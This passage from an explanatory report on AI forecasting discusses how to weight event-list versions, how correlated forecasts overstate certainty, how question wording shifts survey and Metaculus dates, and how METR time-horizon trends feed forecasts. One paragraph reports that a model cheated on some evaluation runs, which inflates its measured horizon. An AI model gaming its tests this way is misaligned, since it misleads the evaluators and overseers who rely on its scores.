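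A full analysis would include many more versions. It would use Panov's list and others, move AI to the year when its economic effects became measurable, and add the logistic and population-based curves. It should also report how many versions give no date.

### Weighting the versions

If a forecaster gives every version of the event list equal weight, anyone can shift the average by adding near-copies of a favourite. It's better to assign weights to the choices that distinguish the versions. For example, the forecaster could decide how likely it is that AI deserves its own entry, then divide that probability among the versions that include it. The forecaster should set these weights before seeing the forecast dates.

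Later evidence can then change the weights. Davidson multiplies each version's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In one of his examples, three versions with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight. After 64 years without AGI, their weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. With the original weights, it would have been 9.5%.

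Event trends give this method little data because new milestones are rare. Modis's 2002 curves can be tested against only one new interval, the 28 years from the Internet to AI. The exponential predicted 13 years and the logistic predicted 38. If actual intervals vary at random around the predicted ones, as in a Poisson process, this result changes equal starting weights to 41% for the exponential and 59% for the logistic.

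Agreement between versions can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Averaging 16 independent forecasts reduces the variance to a sixteenth of that of a single forecast. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging reduces it only to 81%, so the average is only slightly more precise than one forecast. The versions in the table are probably at least that closely correlated, because they all use Modis's dates.

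The same caution applies to arguments that seem more varied. Karnofsky considers four main angles on the burden of proof and discloses that the reports behind three of them came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run. Davidson wrote two of those reports. They use different methods, but people who work together tend to share assumptions about which evidence matters.

### Which event?

Changing the wording of a question can also move a forecast by decades. *Where AI forecasting stands today* reports that a survey of AI researchers implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, but that a minority who were given slightly different wording gave much later dates.

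The survey organisation AI Impacts has measured this effect repeatedly. Its paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. The gap is larger than the 56 years between the earliest and latest forecasts in the first three rows of the table above.

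The forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive and when the first "general" one will, which must also pass a test of robotic skill. One record of the forecasts on 26 July 2026 gives 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Another record for the same day gives August 2028 and October 2032. The stronger definition adds about three years in the first record and about four in the second.

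These forecasting questions have the explicit rules that event lists usually lack. Under Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to meet all the criteria, either in a demonstration or according to a credible statement by its developers. The question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first describes the system and its abilities publicly. Modis would instead use the date when society felt the system's effects, perhaps years later.

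The forecasts have shifted despite clear rules. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date of January 2026 for the weaker system, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. By February 2025, the date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027. Forecasters can change their minds for good reasons, but a 25-year shift is as large as many of those from regrouping milestones.

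None of these targets is the same as transformative AI. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still take years to change the economy, or AI could transform an important industry without passing all of them. An event trend fitted to the rise of farming and industry can't predict when AI will pass either kind of test.

### Comparison with measured capabilities

Trends in AI capabilities draw on far more data than lists of historical milestones provide. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures each model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's series starts in 2019 and covers many models. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

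Fitting a trend to AI models' test results doesn't require deciding whether two models are one historical event, and new results arrive within months. It still requires deciding what counts as success. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

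The next table shows how much this matters for a forecast of when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or about one working year. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for a stricter version of METR's measure.

| Horizon in June 2026 | Doublings needed | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 7.5 | Late 2028 |
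| 71 hours | 4.8 | Early 2028 |
| 270 hours | 2.9 | Mid-2027 |

The scoring rule changes the horizon 24-fold but moves the date by only about 18 months, because the trend is steep. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would bring the first date forward to spring 2028. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three starting points are above that limit.

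Even short-term forecasts based on such trends can go wrong quickly. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had predicted time horizons in mid-January considered the prediction clearly too low by early March. A second prediction, that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but the result was ambiguous on closer inspection. The forecaster could check both predictions against evidence within months, whereas Modis's next milestone isn't due until about 2050.

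Forecasting economic transformation from a 2,000-hour horizon also requires evidence about which jobs consist of tasks that long, how reliably AI must do them, and how quickly firms would adopt AI.
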